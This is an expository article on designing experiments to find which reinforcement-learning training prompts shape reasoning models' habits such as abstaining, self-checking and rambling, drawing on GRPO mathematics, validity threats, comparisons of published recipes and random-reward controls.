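# Which Training Prompts Gave a Reasoning Model Its Dispositions? Experimental Designs for Finding Out

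## Dispositions, training prompts and what it means for one to cause the other

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Developers train many such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or "reasoning RL" for short. The program checks only the final answer, yet models come out of training with different habits that nobody specified, such as re-checking their work, rambling, guessing, or admitting that they are stuck. Developers choose the training problems, so it would be useful to know which of these habits come from that choice.

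When two models differ in how often they admit that a problem has no solution, their training prompts may not be the cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five released models on flawed mathematics problems, many of them missing a necessary condition. The models had instructions to reply "I don't know" when the information was insufficient. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so on 16.9% of the problems and Qwen3-14B on 54.2%. The training prompts may have contributed to this gap, but the models also come from different companies, were built on different pretrained models and differ in size (8 billion parameters against 14 billion). R1-Distill-Llama-8B also never went through reasoning RL. Its developer, DeepSeek, trained it to imitate the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, that had. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, because R1-Distill-Qwen-14B,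 which has as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, abstained on only 37.0%. The figures don't show how much of the gap, if any, came from the training prompts.

### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves across tasks, measured as a rate or score on test prompts that were not used in its training. Researchers who evaluate AI systems mostly call this a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. It catalogues 28 propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer as if expert without the necessary information, which is close to the opposite of the habit in the opening question.

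The difference matters for measurement, because more capability rarely hurts while a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on Liu and colleagues' flawed problems and be useless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into a formula. Each test item has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and a model whose propensity is $\theta$ succeeds on the item with probability proportional to

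$$\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. The product is high only when $\theta$ lies between them. Remove the upper limit and the formula turns into a standard model of ability. In practice this means that an abstention rate on unanswerable problems needs a companion figure on answerable ones.

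A model could also have a low abstention rate because it lacks the capability to detect that a problem is unanswerable. Liu and colleagues tested for this by interrupting models partway through their reasoning and asking for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reached its 10,000-token limit without a conclusion, it gave a correct "I don't know" at one or more of the interruptions. They also trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate answerable from unanswerable problems, and by the end of the reasoning most of these classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. However, repeated interruptions give a model several chances to produce the right phrase, and a follow-up request to explain why the problem is unanswerable reveals that it is. The classifiers show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.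 Still, the most likely explanation is that the models often detect the flaw and answer anyway, which would make much of the failure a matter of disposition.

A model's behavior on one test is not enough to show a disposition. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer, for example because they contain a false premise or lack context. Rates of correct abstention ranged from near-perfect on one dataset to near zero on another, and no model ranked first on every dataset. If new training prompts raise abstention on one dataset, an experimenter can't conclude that they changed a disposition without finding the same effect on other datasets.

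Liu and colleagues' data offer a little evidence that models have stable dispositions. On a second, easier set of flawed problems, all five models abstained more often (30.7% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 82.3% for Qwen3-14B), but their order stayed the same. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensity ratings helped to predict success on benchmarks that the predictor had not seen for 10 of 12 models, though the mean gain was small, at 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found that they could raise or lower most models' propensities almost at will by changing the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A disposition therefore belongs to a model under particular instructions, and a comparison between two models has to keep those instructions the same.

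### From a prompt to an update

Most of the relevant experiments use an algorithm with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The trainer takes one prompt from the training set and samples a group of $G$ answers to it from the current model. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than its group:

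$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Finally, the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) defines the advantage using the sample standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.47 and each wrong answer gets about −0.35. If four are right, the values are about 0.94 and −0.94. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. The advantage applies to the whole text of the answer, so whatever accompanied the success is reinforced too, whether that was a second check of the arithmetic or a lucky guess. Training prompts could therefore shape a disposition that the reward does not measure, because different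 habits lead to right answers on different problems.

When all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean. Strictly the formula then divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention and sets every advantage to zero, which means that the group contributes no reward signal. Only groups with both right and wrong answers do, and *DRIFT* (2026) calls their signal informative. How often does a prompt produce an informative group? Let $p$ be the prompt's pass rate, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. If the $G$ answers are independent, all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all of them wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. What remains is

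$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

For $G = 8$ and $p = 1/2$ this is $1 - 2/256$, or about 0.99. For $p = 1/16$ the chance that all eight answers fail is $(15/16)^8 \approx 0.60$, which leaves about 0.40. For $p = 1/100$ it is about 0.08. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 15 times in 16 is as uninformative as one that it fails 15 times in 16. Doubling the group size $G$ to 16 at $p = 1/16$ raises the figure from 0.40 to 0.64.

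Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 250 competition-style problems picked uniformly at random, and about 38% of the groups in the first ten steps carried no signal. Some recipes, such as DAPO, discard these groups and sample replacements. Sha and colleagues also prove that every informative group has the same sum of squared advantages, $G - 1$, regardless of how its answers split between right and wrong. By that measure, a prompt's difficulty affects how often it contributes but not how much it contributes each time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) cautions that this describes the strength of the reward signal, while the actual change in the weights also depends on the text of the answers. Some recipes also penalize the model for straying from an earlier version of itself, and this penalty can move the weights even when a group is uninformative.

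### Why difficulty is not a fixed treatment

A prompt property is any feature of the training problems that an experimenter could vary, such as subject, answer format, length, solvability or difficulty. Difficulty is harder to classify because the formula measures it as a pass rate, which depends on both the prompt and the model. For example, one model may solve a problem 1 time in 16 while another solves it half the time. The second model would then get an informative group from the same problem about two and a half times as often.

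The pass rate also changes during training. As a model learns to solve a problem, $p$ might climb from 1/16 to 1/2 and then to 15/16. The chance of an informative group rises from 0.40 to 0.99, then drops back to 0.40 and keeps falling towards zero. The model therefore learns little from a "hard" problem at first, most in the middle of the run, and almost nothing once it has mastered the problem.

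People who build software to choose training prompts often have to account for the fact that a prompt's difficulty depends on the model and changes during training. Sha and colleagues use a smaller model's success rates as a first guess for the model in training, but they give sixteen of its answers the weight of about four because they come from a different model. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) shows that if a prompt's last recorded pass rate was 0 and its true rate is now $p$, the next group's rate will exceed the record by exactly $p$ on average. A recorded rate of 0 can only be too low, so the problems marked hopeless will gradually include more that the model can now sometimes solve. *BV-Blend* (2026) instead sorts prompts into four difficulty buckets before reinforcement learning begins and never moves them. That is a reasonable way to keep a comparison consistent, provided readers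 remember that "Hardest" always refers to difficulty at the start.

So an experimenter who wants to vary difficulty has to decide how to define it. One option is to select prompts by the starting model's pass rate and let the rates drift during training, which makes the drift part of the treatment's effect. Another is to keep replacing prompts so that the pass rate stays near a target. A paper would describe either one as "training on harder problems", but they might not produce the same dispositions. The same problem affects properties that are in a prompt's text, such as its subject. Replacing algebra with geometry also changes the pass rates of almost any model. This changes each subject's effective dose, which is its share of the informative groups rather than its share of the dataset.

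### The effect to estimate

What would it mean, then, for the prompts to have caused the difference? König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, supply a definition. Let $\psi$ be a training recipe: the starting model, the prompts, the reward, the algorithm, the settings, the amount of training. Let $a$ be a change to the recipe and $y$ an outcome that someone cares about. The effect of the change is

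$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi],$$

where $y(a)$ is the outcome with the change and $y(\varnothing)$ the outcome without it. For the opening question $a$ is a different set of training prompts and $y$ is the abstention rate. The effect is the expected disposition under the changed prompts minus the expected disposition under the original ones, with the rest of the recipe held fixed. The expectation is there because two runs of one recipe do not give identical models. König and colleagues count the training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, as part of the recipe. For a question about dispositions it makes more sense to let the seed vary and average over it, since nobody wants an explanation that holds for one seed only.

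Much of the evidence cited on this subject doesn't isolate the effect of particular training prompts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts. They also followed Tülu 3, an openly published series of checkpoints, through each stage of its training and found that the RLVR stage made abstention worse. The Tülu comparison is a good one, but it tests the whole stage against no such stage, so it leaves open whether other prompts in that stage would have had the same effect. Even the effect of reasoning training as a whole is in dispute. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite one study in which a full pipeline of supervised training followed by reasoning RL reduced hallucination and another in which reinforcement learning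 often increased it even after supervised training.

An experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, comes much closer. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, then trained the same four again after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable variants. To make the variants they had another language model, o3-mini, delete or blur key information. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On 246 unanswerable test problems that people had verified, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.01 after ordinary training and 0.73 after training with the mixture. That makes 0.72 an estimate of $\tau$. (Shi and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, so the formula for informative groups does not carry over directly.)

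### Four ways the estimate can mislead

König and colleagues use a scheme from the social sciences that divides validity into four kinds: statistical, internal, external and construct. They were writing about large-scale model training in general, and especially about the cheaper substitutes researchers use when they cannot afford the ideal experiment. The scheme applies equally well to reasoning RL, and Shi and colleagues' experiment can illustrate all four kinds.

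Statistical validity is the reliability of a measured result given a finite, noisy sample. With 246 test problems, a rate of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the choice of test problems cannot explain a jump of 0.72. But that standard error does not include variation between training runs. Shi and colleagues report no repeated runs in their main text, so we cannot tell how much the rate would change if the same recipe were run again with a new seed. This hardly matters for an effect this large, but it does matter for the small differences in the same results, such as a rise from 0.00 to 0.01, which amounts to two or three problems on this test.

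That tiny rise was in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while the three larger models gained between 0.72 and 0.88 from the same 10% of unanswerable problems. An effect has external validity if it also holds for the training recipe one cares about, and here it fails to carry over between models within a single paper. The reason is unclear because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is both smaller than the others and specialised in mathematics. Hu and colleagues' survey describes a similar dependence on the starting model for other habits. Models that already verify and backtrack before reinforcement learning gain from it, while models without those habits struggle to benefit from identical training. Describing "the effect of unanswerable problems" without naming the model is therefore risky.

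Construct validity is whether a study measures and manipulates what it claims to. Shi and colleagues count a refusal only if the final answer is the exact phrase "I don't know" in a box, so a response that points out the missing condition in plain prose scores zero. Kirichenko and colleagues accept caveats and partial answers as abstention, but they rely on a language model as judge, which was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had labelled. The two measures could disagree about the same model. It is also unclear how widely the trained habit applies. After training on the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, but this may not show general humility, because a model that had begun to refuse factual questions indiscriminately would have produced the same result. The answerable tests could not rule this out because they were all mathematical. On those,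 accuracy mostly held up (0.88 against 0.90 on grade-school problems), so the model was not refusing everything in mathematics. The treatment was also flawed, since about 13% of o3-mini's variants failed when two of the authors checked a sample.

Internal validity bears most directly on the opening question because it concerns whether the difference is an effect of the supposed cause. In the ordinary runs every problem has an answer, so "I don't know" never earns a reward. In the mixed runs it earns full reward on a tenth of the problems. The prompts and the reward therefore changed together, a problem statisticians call confounding. The change in reward could explain the difference, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It reports that tuning the reward for abstaining was enough to shift the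 balance between accuracy and hallucination. The two causes are hard to separate completely. Under the ordinary reward an unanswerable problem has no right answer to match, so under GRPO every response in a group would be marked wrong and the model would learn nothing from the new prompts. Shi and colleagues' result holds for the combination of prompts and reward, but attributing it to the prompts alone would require further runs, for instance with the prompts held constant and the reward for refusal varied.

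Only two things changed together in that experiment, whereas R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-14B differ in starting model, size, training method and training data.

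## What comparisons of published recipes can and cannot show

Some reasoning models make a fairer comparison than those two, because they share a starting model and their developers have published the recipes. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's two large models, R1-Zero and R1, and a smaller one trained from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba. Two other teams started from the same Qwen model and tried to match DeepSeek's results: Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DAPO*, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47%, and the DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero models of the same size scored 50% and 48.1%. If two of these models also differed in a habit such as checking their work, could a reader trace the difference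 to the training prompts?

### What each team used

R1-Zero has the simplest recipe of DeepSeek's models. Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model earned reward for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning inside the required tags.

R1's training had more stages than R1-Zero's. It began with thousands of reasoning examples, which human annotators and then another model had rewritten in a conversational style. Guo and colleagues preferred examples that included reflection and verification. A first round of RL followed, then supervised training on about 800,000 samples, then a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues attribute R1's vivid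 style mainly to their own engineering. R1's habit of checking its work may likewise come as much from the examples as from any RL prompt.

Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, collected 17,000 competition problems and had a language model rewrite them where necessary so that every answer is an integer. One problem had the answer $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The new version gives the form of the answer as $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19. This makes answers easy to check, but it also reveals that the solution contains a square root. Hu and colleagues, at StepFun and Tsinghua, gathered 129,000 problems for Open-Reasoner-Zero and used PPO, which evaluates each answer relative to a second network's prediction instead of a group average.

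| | R1-Zero | R1 | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Guo and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
| Starting model | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3-Base, after supervised training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Prompts | Mathematics, code, science and logic, about 80,000 listed | The same kinds plus 66,000 general prompts | 17,000 mathematics problems | 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems |
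| Filtering | No proofs; any difficulty filter not stated | No proofs; any difficulty filter not stated | During training, no prompts with all answers right or all wrong | No proofs or multiple choice; no pass rates of zero or close to one; last stage on 13,000 hard problems |
| Reward | Correctness and format | Correctness, format, consistent language; reward models for general prompts | Correctness, with a penalty for length | Correctness |
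| Algorithm | GRPO | GRPO | Modified GRPO | PPO |
| Answers per prompt | 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Length limit (tokens) | 32,768, later 65,536 | 32,768 in the first round | 20,480 | Not stated |
| Training compute (H800 GPU-hours) | 101,000 | 41,000, plus 5,000 to create supervised data | Not stated | Not stated |

In March 2025, Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical training details. The current version, by Guo and colleagues, describes the data at length, but R1-Zero's prompts are still hard to identify. They report 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions, and say this was 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a dataset of 208,000 questions, but the reasoning prompts they list total about 80,000, or 88,000 if that total does not already include 8,000 bug-fixing problems. They also credit two people with a "data selection strategy"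 for RL, but their description of the data does not explain the strategy.

The amount of training is also hard to compare. Hu and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B needed only a tenth of the training steps of DeepSeek's 32B model. However, each of their steps uses 8,192 answers (64 for each of 128 prompts), while each of DeepSeek's uses 512. If both teams count a step as one update of the model, as their descriptions suggest, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B used 1.6 times as many answers as DeepSeek's model.

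More disclosure would help with these gaps, but the table still would not be a fair test of the prompts. *NebulaExp-8B* (ZTE NebulaL0 Post-Training Team, 2026) sets out to document a whole pipeline, from raw data to final evaluation. The team trained Qwen3-8B-base on answers written by larger Qwen models, then applied GRPO to problems of medium difficulty, which raised its average reasoning score from 73.88 to 75.17. This model differs from DAPO's in size and generation. Also unlike DAPO's, it learned from other models' reasoning before RL began, so any habit of self-checking might come from those models.

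Papers can use the same word, such as "difficulty", but define it differently. Hu and colleagues call a problem hard if their own partly trained 32B model solved it fewer than 4 times in 64. The ZTE team labeled a problem in its supervised data medium if the base model scored at least 0.25 and below 0.5 over four attempts. If that score is the share of attempts that succeeded, "medium" means exactly one success in four. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 would get that label 25% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.1 would get it 29% of the time.

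### Why a difference between recipes has no single cause

In an invented example with four recipes, two teams used easy prompts, a short length limit and small groups of answers. The other two used hard prompts, a long limit and large groups.

| Recipe | Hard prompts | Long limit | Large groups | Answers with self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | 20% |
| B | No | No | No | 24% |
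| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 54% |

Suppose each factor simply adds some number of percentage points: $\alpha$ for hard prompts, $\beta$ for the long limit and $\gamma$ for large groups. Recipes C and D average 52% and A and B average 22%, so

$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma = 30.$$

The four recipes let us estimate only the sum of the three effects. Hard prompts might account for all 30 points, or for none, with the long limit responsible instead. They might also reduce self-checking by 20 points while the other two factors raise it by 50. A hundred more recipes with the same two patterns would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the effects. A single recipe with hard prompts, a short limit and small groups would help. If it produced 37% self-checking, $\alpha$ would be about 15, at least when the other two factors are absent. A factorial design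 plans such combinations in advance.

Published recipes resemble this example but have more factors. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B share a starting model and differ in nearly every other row of the table. Their AIME scores are within two points of each other, which could mean either that the differences matter little or that large effects cancel out. There are also more factors than recipes, so a regression could not separate the factors' effects even if no two factors had changed together. Collecting more recipes might not help much, because teams often copy several settings at once from each other.

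A table of recipes can also show differences that have no effect on the trained model. In DAPO, Yu and colleagues give a wrong answer a reward of −1, whereas Hu and colleagues give it 0. DAPO standardizes rewards within each group, as GRPO does, so changing its rewards from −1 and 1 to 0 and 1 would leave every advantage unchanged as long as no length penalty applied. A reader with only the table could not tell this difference from one that changes the model's behavior.

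Some teams varied their training data while keeping their own recipe. Hu and colleagues compared datasets ranging from 7,500 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark to a 57,000-problem version of their own collection. Answers grew longer as the dataset grew. This comes closer to showing an effect of prompts on a disposition than anything in the table, but the larger datasets also drew on other sources, so quantity, subject and difficulty may all have changed. In the final stage of training, they switched to 13,000 hard problems for 100 steps and also lowered the learning rate, so either change could have caused a new habit that appeared in those steps.

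### DAPO's stepwise ablation

An ablation compares runs that differ in one chosen part of the recipe. Guo and colleagues used one to study a disposition when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for reasoning in a single language. The model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward, but kept its language consistent when the reward was included. This is good evidence that the reward reduced mixing, but it doesn't show whether prompts in both Chinese and English had encouraged the mixing.

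In a longer series of experiments, Yu and colleagues began with plain GRPO, added one technique at a time, and recorded the AIME score after each addition.

| Technique added | What it changes | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalizes answers increasingly from 16,384 tokens | 41 |
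| Token-level loss | Gives each token equal weight, however long the answer | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces prompts with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

Every run in the series used the same starting model, the same 17,000 problems and the same rule for checking answers. The series therefore shows that the same dataset can lead to a score of 30 or 50, and that a low score in someone else's reproduction need not mean the prompts were bad. But it can't show how much the choice of problems contributed, because that choice never varied. The individual gains also depend on the order in which the techniques were added. Dynamic sampling added 8 points to a recipe that already contained the other four techniques, and it might have added more or less to plain GRPO.

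The scores in the series measure accuracy, but two of the techniques bear on dispositions. Ordinary GRPO first averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer carries a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. When a long, rambling answer is wrong, each token is therefore corrected only weakly. Yu and colleagues found that this made answers grow unhealthily long, with gibberish and repetition in very long ones, and that weighting all tokens equally limited the growth. So two models trained on identical prompts could ramble to different degrees because their trainers average over tokens differently.

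Clip-Higher loosens GRPO's usual limit on how much one update can raise a word's probability, which might affect self-checking. The usual limit is typically 1.2 times the old probability, so a word at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a word at 0.9 is effectively unlimited. If self-checking words such as "wait" are rare at the start of training, a looser limit could let them spread sooner. Yu and colleagues did not test this, which would require counting such words before and after the change.

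### How dynamic sampling changes the data

Yu and colleagues list dynamic sampling among the techniques of their algorithm, and it brought the largest gain. But it also changes which problems the model learns from, even though the dataset on disk stays the same, because the trainer replaces prompts whose groups of responses are uninformative until it has a full batch of 512.

Suppose half of the dataset has a pass rate of 1/2 and the other half a pass rate of 1/100. In an ordinary batch of 512, almost all of the 256 easier prompts would produce an informative group, but only about 38 of the 256 harder ones would. With dynamic sampling, the trainer would draw about 890 prompts and keep roughly 446 easier and 66 harder ones. The harder prompts have an effective dose of 13% in both cases, but with dynamic sampling each update uses 74% more informative groups.

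The difference grows as the model improves. Suppose the pass rates have risen to 0.999 on the easier half and 1/16 on the harder half. An ordinary batch would contain about 4 informative groups from the easier half and 165 from the harder half. Dynamic sampling would still fill the batch with 512 informative groups, about 500 of them from the harder half, so each update would give the model about three times as much practice on hard problems as it would get without the technique. Yu and colleagues observed that the share of prompts with all answers right kept rising during training, so some such shift probably happened in their runs.

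The last 8 points, and any habit that appeared after the change, could therefore come from steadier updates or from more practice on problems at the edge of the model's ability. An experimenter could test this by turning dynamic sampling off and enlarging the ordinary batches until they held as many informative groups on average. Any remaining difference would have to come from something other than the extra practice.

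### Differences that come from the measurement

The three AIME scores at the start of this comparison were also measured in three different ways. Yu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, Guo and colleagues over 64, and Hu and colleagues over 16. Yu and colleagues set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 1.0 and top-p, which excludes the least likely words, to 0.7. Guo and colleagues set temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95.

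A model's score depends partly on how it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the test settings that developers used for 21 reasoning models. Among the settings reported, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and attempts per problem from 1 to 64. The paper also reports new tests of nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing only the random seed of the test gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on small benchmarks such as AIME, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15%, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8%.

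Averaging 32 attempts reduces a standard deviation of 5 points to about 0.9, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 1.25. If DAPO's 32B model is about as noisy as the least noisy of these smaller models, the one-point gain from token-level loss could be test noise, but the 8-point gain from dynamic sampling is too large for that. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated only the tests, so these figures leave out variation between training runs, which would add to the noise.

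Dispositions are harder to compare than accuracy because the teams have no common measure. Guo and colleagues counted ten words in R1-Zero's answers that three experts had chosen, including "wait", "verify" and "but", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. The answers also became much longer, which would raise the count of almost any word, so the result may overstate how much the model's habits changed. Hu and colleagues counted answers that contained at least one of five expressions, such as "recheck" or "however". They found that correct answers containing one were longer than the average answer and took this as a sign of extra thinking. But a long answer has more chances to contain "however", so this pattern could appear even if reflection did not make answers longer. Yu and colleagues report that self-checking was virtually absent early in training and appeared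 later, and they illustrate this with examples.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, describes two further problems. The first is that some papers give the trained model more attempts than the baseline and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time on one attempt will solve it at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time, so the extra attempts alone can produce a large gap. Studies of dispositions can make the same mistake. If a study checks whether one model ever admits ignorance in 16 attempts, it has to give the other model 16 attempts too. Tu and colleagues also re-ran published models under matched conditions, and for two of them the results differed from the reported AIME 2024 scores by 7.87 and 6.14 points, though part of each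 gap reflects differences in how the original papers calculated their scores. The second problem is contaminated benchmarks, where the model may have seen the test problems before.

A second problem with these comparisons is that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. A model can gain accuracy on a factual test just by attempting more questions, because guesses are sometimes right and abstentions earn no credit. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while R1 left only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy on the newly attempted ones was modest.

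Among the smaller models, training to imitate R1's output was enough, without reasoning RL, to produce nearly all of the drop in abstentions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's output left 102, and one trained with reasoning RL left 103. At 32 billion parameters, the corresponding numbers were 2,492, 76 and 63. However, Tu and colleagues count a question as unanswered when they can't extract an answer from the response, so some of the instruct models' "abstentions" may have been answers in an unexpected format.

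### A reproduction that looked at behavior

Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reported on its attempt to reproduce DAPO from Qwen2.5-32B. The team read the model's reasoning during training and found the self-checking that earlier papers had praised. It also found that the opposite was common. In what the team calls the "Oops Moment", the model reaches the correct answer, starts an unnecessary check and changes its answer to a wrong one. In one example, the model wrote that it wanted to double-check, introduced a condition about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" and ended with the wrong number.

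Counts of reflective words are hard to interpret because "wait" can begin a check that corrects a wrong answer or one that replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A rising count does not show which has become more common. The disposition to re-check and the ability to re-check well therefore need separate measures. One could record how often a model revises correct intermediate answers and how often it revises incorrect ones.

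The observation also suggests why training might reward a habit that does visible harm. Let $q$ be the chance that the model's first answer to a problem is right. Suppose a check rescues a wrong first answer with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. Checking then raises the expected reward when

$$(1 - q)\,r > q\,s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{r}{r+s}.$$

If $r = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, checking raises expected reward on problems that the model would otherwise get right less than two thirds of the time and lowers it on easier ones. A model trained mostly on hard problems might therefore learn to check everything, then spoil correct answers on easy problems. Qwen Pilot did not test this explanation, and a single reproduction can't establish it, because every part of the recipe contributed to the result.

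Qwen Pilot reports a second effect, this one from the prompts themselves. The training prompts told the model to introduce its result with the word "Answer:", but the base model had learned to put results in a box. Reasoning became more stable when the team changed the prompts to match the earlier training. Comparisons of datasets rarely mention such an instruction, although it appears in every prompt and its effect may depend on the starting model.

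### What recipe comparisons are good for

Published recipes are a good source of hypotheses. According to Guo and colleagues, R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. They present this as the model learning new forms of reflection at particular stages, and they describe its growing thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But they doubled the length limit at step 8,200, and they say that answer length jumped as a result. One hypothesis is that the longer limit also produced much of the spike in "wait". Evidence that the spike began in the 200 steps before the change would count against this, but a run that kept the old limit would be a better test.

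Comparisons can also refute claims that a factor is necessary, because one counterexample is enough. Hu and colleagues saw reflective language increase with PPO and no reward for format, so a model doesn't need GRPO or a format reward to develop the habit. DAPO's self-checking emerged from 17,000 mathematics problems, so code, science and logic prompts aren't necessary either. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters isn't necessary either. These conclusions hold even though the recipes differ in many other ways, provided that the factor was really absent and the habit really present. However, a factor that isn't necessary may still have an effect. Code prompts, for example, might double the rate of self-checking or produce a different kind of it.

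Comparing published recipes cannot show the effect of a factor they all share. R1-Zero, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero all trained on competition mathematics and rewarded correct answers, though control runs with random rewards raise doubts about the role of that reward. They also started from pretrained models whose training data may have included examples of self-checking. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's recipe had no supervised stage, which shows that worked examples do not have to be added between pretraining and RL, but not that the model had never seen any.

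## Control runs with random rewards and uncontaminated tests

The published recipes all reward correct answers, but a control run can show what effect that reward had. The experimenter keeps the starting model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same, but assigns rewards by coin flip instead of checking answers. If the model still double-checks its work more after this training than before, rewarding correct answers cannot have caused the increase in that run.

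A run with random rewards is a negative control. It lacks the supposed cause, so any effect that remains must have another source. Rewarding answers by coin flip keeps the prompts and removes only the link between an answer's quality and its reward. Most claims about prompts depend on that link, so the run is a useful test of them. For example, hard problems might teach a model to check its work because checking is rewarded more often on hard problems. With random rewards, checking is rewarded no more often than anything else.

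### Five rewards, ten starting models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same math problems with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
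| Incorrect | The starting model's most common answer, where that answer is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The incorrect reward is less useful as a control because Shao and colleagues had to restrict that run to problems where the majority answer was wrong, which changed the prompts as well as the reward. A wrong answer can also follow mostly sound reasoning, so this reward still carries some information.

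Rewarding answers at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 eventually brought gains of 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero changed nothing. At 0.001, with 16 answers per prompt, only about 1.6% of prompts had any rewarded answer, or roughly one in each batch of 64.

The other nine starting models responded differently. OLMo2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and "SFT" marks a version that received supervised training on instructions.

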